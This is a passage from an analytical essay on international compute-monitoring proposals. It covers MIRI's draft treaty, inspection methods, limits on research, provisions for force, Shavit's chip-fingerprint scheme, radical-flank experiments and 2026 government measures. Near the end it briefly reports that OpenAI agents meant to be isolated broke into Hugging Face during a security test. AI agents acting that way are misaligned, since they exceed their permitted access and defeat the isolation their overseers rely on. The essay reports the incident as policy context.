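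The figure of sixteen comes from the training limits. At 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the ban by accident, and breaking it deliberately would be slow. But an exempt cluster of sixteen chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, enough to break the limit on retraining existing models. The chips' combined 1.28 terabytes of fast memory can't hold a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, so this would work only for smaller or compressed models. The gap still matters because developers now get much of their progress from further training of existing models.

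The treaty draft turns the essay's demand to "track all GPUs sold" into a duty to follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap yearly production. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

Yudkowsky had wanted to shut down all large clusters. The draft would let them run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. Scher describes a method based on network traffic. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, whereas groups of chips that only run finished models exchange little data. Inspectors could put a slow connection between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would make a large training run very inefficient. He concedes that this works only if nobody gets much better at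 training over slow connections, which methods such as DiLoCo already make easier. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Restrictions on research

The draft's largest addition to Yudkowsky's demands is limits on research. Article VIII restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but argue that without the restrictions, the compute limit would have to fall so low that governments would be policing home computers.

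To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some companies. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. In August, Scher called his list of methods a "kitchen sink approach" and said he was not sure it would work.

In the United States, the restrictions might also be unconstitutional. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. A company barred from publishing a better training method would have good reason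 to ask the Court for a ruling.

### Article XII and the airstrike sentence

The one reason Yudkowsky gave in TIME for a strike was that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. Article XII of the draft treaty also covers members, and requires "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. Governments would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 reserves cyber and military action for cases "in extremis".

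A government that used force would have to explain publicly why it was acting, what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow the other government. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and the council would review the action.

These improve on a single sentence, but they restrict an attacker less than they seem to. A government may skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and Article XII cites the "scale and speed" of the threat as a reason for acting early. Almost any government that wanted to strike could claim an emergency. The definitions also help the attacker, because any unauthorized AI development beyond the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. An unapproved run just above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen H100s, might qualify. Bombing a university over such a run would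 plainly be disproportionate, but the attacking government would be the first to judge that.

The review would come after the strike. Council decisions need the agreement of both the United States and China, so if either had carried out the attack, it could presumably block a finding against itself. Members also promise in advance not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. Countries that never joined, the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, have made no such promise.

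Scher and colleagues state the threat explicitly, though they say similar agreements often leave it unstated. They think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect, which was also Yudkowsky's reason for being explicit. Article XII leaves out his willingness to risk a nuclear exchange. They come closer to his position in a footnote to Article I, where they call a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

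### What the book asks for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stay closer to the TIME essay, suggesting that monitoring begin at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. The team's August version also used eight H100-equivalents. The November draft uses sixteen but allows for going back to eight. A footnote on the book's website acknowledges that sixteen is twice what the book calls clearly safe.

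One hostile reviewer reported that the book calls on countries to bomb unregistered data centers even at the risk of nuclear war. The reviewer quoted the book's reason, that "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". If that summary is fair, Yudkowsky had not retreated from the most controversial part of his essay. The word "unregistered" implies that a country could avoid a strike by registering its data centers, and his TED talk had also left countries a way to avoid one.

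The book also goes beyond the essay on research, calling for a shutdown of "any and all AI research and development that could result in superintelligence". Kraus (2025), who quotes this call in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks less drastic measures could also help, particularly if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align. The team responds to such proposals that nobody can tell in advance which training run will be the dangerous one, so a milder rule might come into force too late.

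| | TIME essay, 2023 | Draft on the book's website, 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new training runs | Falling, no figure | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Large clusters | Shut down | Run existing models under inspection | Run existing models under inspection |
| Who decides | Not stated | Fifteen countries, mostly by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Not stated | Automatic if the agency does not reply in 30 days | In writing, from both countries' inspectors |
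| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Not stated | Majority vote | Both countries must agree |
| Force | Airstrike on a rogue data center | After other measures, except in emergencies | After other measures, except in emergencies |

### Would two rivals accept this?

Rivals have accepted each other's inspectors before. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's former missile factories for thirteen years. The first START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. But the inspectors at the missile factories could not go inside, though they could weigh the trucks that came out and x-ray some of them. AI inspectors would be inside the data center all the time and would examine training code and data, which companies guard closely. Article VII allows lighter checks at military and intelligence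 sites. Generals might insist on this, but those sites are also the best places to hide a forbidden project.

The vetoes are harder to imagine, because they would let a Chinese inspector stop an American university from training a fairly small model, and an American inspector do the same in China. The agency could make an exception for medical research, but either government could veto that too. Each side would probably approve the other's runs in quiet times to get its own approved, but in a crisis over Taiwan, either could halt all medium-sized training in the other country within a day.

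Taiwan is a problem for the agreement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement.

The worst flaw is that challenge inspections need the consent of the whole council. If American intelligence found signs of a secret cluster in China, the Chinese government could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An American president whose request had been blocked could still rely on spies and satellites, and the technical agency would have to share everything it knew. After that, the main remedy left would be Article XII,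 which lets a member act without anyone's permission. The veto makes the agreement easier to sign, but it could lead members to use sanctions or force sooner. Letting each country order a fixed number of inspections in the other would be safer. The draft already caps inspections at twenty a year in any one country.

China might also object to being held in second place, because American companies would keep their best existing models and Chinese companies could not legally train anything to match them. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but it would mostly give up the chance to extend that lead.

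In the November draft, the United States and China can amend the agreement for everyone. Other countries would have less say than under the version on the book's website, where every member votes on overall policy. Joining would let them own AI chips in quantity, which only members may do. Any member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable all its large clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such penalties may not be enough. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

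### Whether it would still be enough

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". They repeated this in a version for a 2026 conference, and warned both times that progress in AI could weaken the agreement.

In their notes on Article VII, Scher and colleagues wrote that the models existing in 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. As long as that is true, inspectors only have to prevent training. They added that it is far harder to check that a running model is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

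By December 2026 this judgment looks out of date. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. In Anthropic's April comparison, a model made better research decisions than people more often than not. Kraus's review, published a year ago, describes the book's story of Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Kraus called the hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. Models that can do such mathematics can probably find better training methods too, though this doesn't mean that today's models could take over the world, as Sable does.

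The draft would leave those models running on millions of chips. An inspector could confirm that a data center was only running existing models, and so obeying the training limits, even if those models were doing banned research. To catch that, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. Some companies already scan their customers' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, so the task is not hopeless, but letting a rival government check the results would be harder. Tracking 5,000 researchers would also achieve less if a company could run thousands of copies of a model that does the same work.

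The training limit is less outdated. If training methods become three to ten times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 could achieve about as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in November 2025. A legal run could therefore produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1, or better. R1 did not endanger anyone's survival, and the council could lower the limit. Finding the chips would be harder than in 2025, since there are probably more than twice as many of them. Scher had also warned that a government that expects inspectors within a year may build a secret data center before they come.

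An agreement signed now would probably still prevent the next very large training run, at least in the countries that joined, but governments could not rely on it to stop people from using existing models to get around the ban. To get the assurance Scher and colleagues promised in 2025, governments would have to supervise what the most capable models do or switch them off. Switching them off would bring the agreement much closer to the shutdown Yudkowsky demanded in 2023.

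## Whether the essay changed what later compute-monitoring proposals asked for

The TIME essay unsurprisingly influenced MIRI's draft treaty, which came from Yudkowsky's own institute. Most people who have proposed monitoring AI chips since March 2023 work elsewhere and ask for much less than he does. The essay could have affected them in two opposite ways.

The essay could have helped later compute-monitoring proposals, because a register of chips sounds modest next to a worldwide ban backed by airstrikes. Scholars of social movements call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme members make its moderates look reasonable. The essay could also have hurt the proposals by linking chip tracking to war in the minds of officials and journalists. Researchers who wanted to be taken seriously would then have asked for less, which would be a negative radical flank effect.

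If the essay helped the case for compute monitoring, proposals after March 2023 would probably go further than earlier ones, and proponents might present them as the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's. If it hurt the case, later proposals would probably be narrower and explicitly rule out force, and some proponents would admit in private that they had held back. Moderates would leave out airstrikes either way, so that omission alone is not evidence for either effect. If the essay made little difference, later proposals would mostly continue work that was already under way.

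### What researchers wanted before the essay

A detailed plan for monitoring training runs appeared nine days before the essay, on 20 March 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how governments could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) The design has three parts:

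1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the piece of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a short fingerprint of the copy where an inspector can find it later.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model. To check that the record matches the fingerprint, inspectors repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust. They never have to see the developer's data.
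3. Governments follow each chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips, because one incriminating fingerprint exposes the whole run. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share u of everything the world's chips can do in 30 days, and each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average. A randomly chosen chip that took part then has a 95% chance of holding at least one. To have a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors have to examine about

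2.4 / u

chips every 30 days. (Strictly, this holds for a run that reaches double the limit, since a fingerprint from before the limit proves nothing.)

Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors, each checking a thousand chips a year, could catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors at the time. The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the compute limit. With 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly the global total for the end of 2026, catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 38,000 checks a year, or 38 inspectors. Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take 3.8 million checks a year, or 3,800 inspectors.

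Shavit acknowledged that the design was not ready to use. Nobody had a reliable way to tell a genuine training record from a forgery, and researchers had already fooled the existing methods. Training is hard to distinguish from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might never get the necessary software.

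He also left out force. He called the system "fundamentally non-coercive" because it depends on the continuing consent of those being inspected. A company that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties. A country that refused inspection would look guilty, but he proposed no punishment for it. He also ruled out policing people's own computers, on ethical grounds. He made these choices before the essay appeared, so it can't explain them, and a later researcher who made the same ones wasn't necessarily reacting to Yudkowsky.

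Others were also working on compute monitoring. In August 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and several Anthropic employees sent the British government a detailed proposal for it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter also asked for compute to be tracked. Shavit cited a forthcoming paper by Girish Sastry and others as "concurrent work" that surveyed the policy options. That paper appeared eleven months later.

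### Four proposals after the essay

The Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* on 12 April 2023, two weeks after the essay. The institute recommended that governments give a developer access to large amounts of AI compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment, monitor how data centers use their compute, and require chips whose software alerts regulators to unauthorized large training runs. It cited Shavit for the chip software. It also recommended requiring suppliers of chips and cloud computing to check who their customers are.

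Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies use them. They thought tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" toward making this workable. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI improves each year. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow before any international body existed.

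President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. That threshold was about five times the size of GPT-4's run, and no publicly known model had reached it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. MIRI's draft exempts no cluster larger than 16 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

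*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Shavit had cited before it was published, described a long list of measures without endorsing any. It had nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI. One measure is an international register of AI chips, to which makers and sellers would report every transfer. Another is a physical limit on how fast chips can exchange data, which would stop people from linking enough of them for a very large run. A third would require several parties to consent before a risky run could start.

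| Proposal | Scope | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, March 2023 (before the essay) | AI chips, not personal computers | Whatever rules governments agree on | Records on each chip and random inspections, with the owner's consent |
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Large amounts of AI compute, owned or rented | No figure; access only after a risk assessment | National regulators, with alerts from the chips |
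| OpenAI, May 2023 | Projects above a high threshold of capability or compute | No figure; perhaps a limit on yearly progress | International inspections and audits, after voluntary and national steps |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Runs above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biology) and very large clusters | None | A duty to report |
| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | Industrial-scale AI compute | Options include caps built into the hardware | Options include remote control of chips and shared consent to large runs |

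These proposals did not get steadily weaker after March 2023, although the negative account predicts that they would. The Future of Life Institute asked for more than its own letter had two weeks earlier. It also went further than Shavit in one respect, because it wanted an alert, while his system mainly finds violations afterward. OpenAI asked for an international agency with real powers. Only the executive order was clearly milder than Shavit's design, because it relied on companies to report honestly. But governments often begin with a reporting rule, and researchers had not finished the technology needed for anything stricter.

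There is little evidence for the positive account either. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor OpenAI mentioned the essay, discussed military force, or explained leaving it out, so neither used the essay to present itself as the moderate alternative. Both probably knew about it, since Altman had tweeted about Yudkowsky that February and a reporter had read from the essay at the White House.

The closest thing to a reply comes near the end of OpenAI's post, where Altman and his coauthors wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Yudkowsky was an obvious target, but they didn't name him, and they objected to surveillance rather than to war. OpenAI was trying to build superintelligence, so it had its own reasons to reject a ban.

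Sastry and colleagues explained at length why they were cautious. They feared that monitoring could invade privacy, expose trade secrets to spies and concentrate power, so they recommended leaving small users alone. Their list of main risks doesn't include an association with airstrikes. They didn't endorse any policy, but Shavit had described their paper as an overview of policy options before the essay existed, and an overview doesn't need to take sides. Their neutrality therefore doesn't have to mean that the essay had made the subject awkward.

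The acknowledgments are the strongest evidence of continuity. Shavit thanked six of the nineteen people who later wrote the 2024 paper for their comments, including Lennart Heim, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo. He also thanked three of the six people OpenAI later credited for helping with its post. So a fairly small group who already knew one another's work contributed to most of these proposals, and they were discussing compute monitoring before the TIME essay appeared.

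None of this evidence shows whether the essay persuaded researchers to drop bolder proposals, because proposals that were never written can't be compared with the published ones.

### What people in AI policy told one another

Some people in the field thought the essay had done damage. In a LessWrong discussion of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, one member recalled conversations with people who called Yudkowsky's mention of military force one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. They cited Twitter threads in which opponents mocked it. He thought many people working on AI risk would agree, if pressed, that force is sometimes justified, but avoided saying so for fear of committing a gaffe.

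This is the best support for the negative account, but it is secondhand and concerns airstrikes rather than monitoring. These people had learned to keep quiet about airstrikes, but they may have asked for just as much monitoring. Even the silence about force was partly a habit of one community. Someone who worked on policy in Washington replied that the gaffe in that city would be to call AI a major threat to national security and then rule out a military response. By 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could include attacks on data centers in a strategy paper without ending their careers in policy.

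A third member had worried in 2023 that the essay would make AI safety as a whole look bad. He later changed his mind because so many different people had begun to voice concern about AI that each group could say it was not like the others. This is close to the positive effect, in which a moderate gains by pointing to someone more extreme, but he credited the variety of voices rather than the essay.

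### The data center bill

Yudkowsky himself makes the most direct claim of influence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he recalls that some people asked his opinion of their plan to ban new data centers nationwide until the country had sensible regulations. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations. He writes that he was amazed and a little humbled that his words "plausibly" had any effect.

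Yudkowsky doesn't name the plan, but it is almost certainly the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, less than three weeks before Yudkowsky's article. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Its definition covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. A 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 H100s.

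The halt would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. One condition is that the government approve AI products before their release, to make sure, among other things, that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others concern jobs, electricity bills, the climate and union labor.

Section 4 closely matches Yudkowsky's account. It would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill would impose in the United States. Few if any countries have such laws, so this would stop nearly all American exports of AI hardware. The ban would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. To enforce it, the Commerce Department would need to know where exported chips ended up, which is a good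 part of the tracking Yudkowsky asked for.

The rest of the bill has little in common with the TIME essay. Existing data centers could keep training models of any size, and the bill contains no limit on compute and no provision for the use of force. The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its water use, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and much else, but it would not have to count the chips or list the training runs.

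The bill's findings quote the Future of Life Institute's letter, OpenAI's post of May 2023 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but they don't mention Yudkowsky. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, states that the export ban is meant to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to be first "to build an AI that destroys the planet". The phrase about destroying the planet sounds like Yudkowsky, but the concern about jobs is an older theme of Sanders's. Daly's Associated Press report on the bill, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), opened with protection for workers, consumers and the environment.

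If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, he broadened the text of a bill by explaining in person why a national ban would fail. That would be ordinary persuasion rather than a radical flank effect in either direction. The essay may have helped him get the conversation, as may his 2025 book. Nobody else in the conversation has publicly confirmed his account, and a sponsor worried about American jobs moving abroad might have thought of an export rule anyway.

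The bill has not become law. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, judged it unlikely to advance in the Congress that ends in January 2027. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### Experiments on radical flanks

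Historical cases are weak evidence on whether radicals help moderates, because cause and effect are easy to confuse. Radicals may turn to extreme measures when moderates are already gaining support, and then seem to have caused the gains. The TIME essay's effect is similarly hard to isolate because it came out on the same day as the Future of Life Institute's letter, which might account for any rise in support for monitoring that spring.

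To get around this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, for example, the group wanted to end fossil fuel use either over 15 years or within one year, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

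Separating aims from tactics matters for judging the essay, because Yudkowsky pursued extreme aims by publishing a magazine article, which is not an extreme tactic. The table gives the average support for the moderate group, measured on a different scale in each experiment.

| First group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights | Support for the moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
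| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, averaged over both kinds of aims. Each gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison with the radicals, and participants identified with it more.

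Radical aims did not have this effect. Participants supported the moderates slightly more after reading about a peaceful group with radical aims, the case closest to Yudkowsky's, but the overall effect of aims on support was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.72 and 0.71). In the animal rights experiment, radical aims made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group, but this result did not recur in the climate experiment, which was larger and preregistered.

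In the essay, governments would carry out any airstrike under an agreement, so it is part of the policy Yudkowsky wanted rather than a tactic his movement used to get it, even though it is violent. The distinction is a little blurred, because some of the radical animal rights activists in the first experiment had only advocated violence. A reader who wrongly took the essay as a call to attack data centers might have reacted as participants did to radical tactics. If so, the misquotations that Yudkowsky complained of could have helped the moderates more than what he actually wrote.

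The experiments measured support for a group, but compute monitoring needs support for a policy. Simpson and colleagues also asked about policies and personal behavior, such as eating less meat, and found that radical tactics barely changed the answers, so the radicals neither harmed nor advanced the wider cause. Support for the radical group itself did fall, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the first experiment, when its aims were extreme.

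The setup may also have favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast vivid, and nobody suggested to them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who link moderates to radicals could weaken or even reverse the effect. Marc Andreessen used the airstrike sentence to make such a link.

To test the essay's effect properly, researchers would need to show it to some people and a milder article to others, then ask both groups about a chip register. Opinion polls can't replace this experiment. The spring 2023 poll about extinction, for example, did not separate people who had read Yudkowsky from those who had not, and worry about AI is different from support for tracking chips.

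### Other causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had talked to a capable AI system for the first time. This created an audience for the open letter, Yudkowsky's essay and the policy papers, so they might have appeared close together even if none had influenced the others.

The six-month pause letter is another possible influence on later proposals. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute was praising its own work, and the conversation had started earlier, but the sponsors of the 2026 bill did quote the letter at length.

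American export controls best explain the details of the compute proposals. In October 2022, five months before the essay, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials then needed to know which chips counted as advanced and where they went. Chinese companies got around the rules by renting chips from cloud providers, the Financial Times reported on 9 March 2023. Researchers proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and the October 2023 executive order on AI adopted the idea. Sastry and colleagues trace this part of the order directly to the gap in the export controls. No similar evidence links the order to Yudkowsky's essay, although the administration knew about it.

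The AI incidents of 2026 came too late to influence any of the proposals in the table, but they may explain why governments acted that autumn. In July, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. *So where's this AI thing going?*, a post on LessWrong, credits Coxon's statement and one by OpenAI's chief scientist with widening the range of opinions people can voice without seeming absurd. Three and a half years after the essay, people inside the leading companies were voicing alarm themselves, so officials didn't need Yudkowsky to make milder measures look moderate.

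The Sanders bill came before these incidents, so they can't explain its export ban. The ban remains the clearest case in which Yudkowsky probably changed what a proposal asked for.

### What governments had accepted by December 2026

Governments have accepted training compute as a way to decide which AI developers to scrutinize, but the laws in the European Union and California don't limit how large a model anyone can train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, kept the 10²⁶ threshold from the federal order that Trump had revoked, and requires the largest developers above it to publish their safety plans.

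The United States requires licenses for many chip exports, and Congress was close to requiring location checks on chips, mainly to keep the technology from China. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

The newest American measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, not just systems more capable than humans. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that November.

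Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have promised something like the first recommendation in the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 paper, which was outside audits. The second was control over access to compute, but Reuters described no commitment to limit training or to let anyone count the companies' chips, most of which Nvidia designs.
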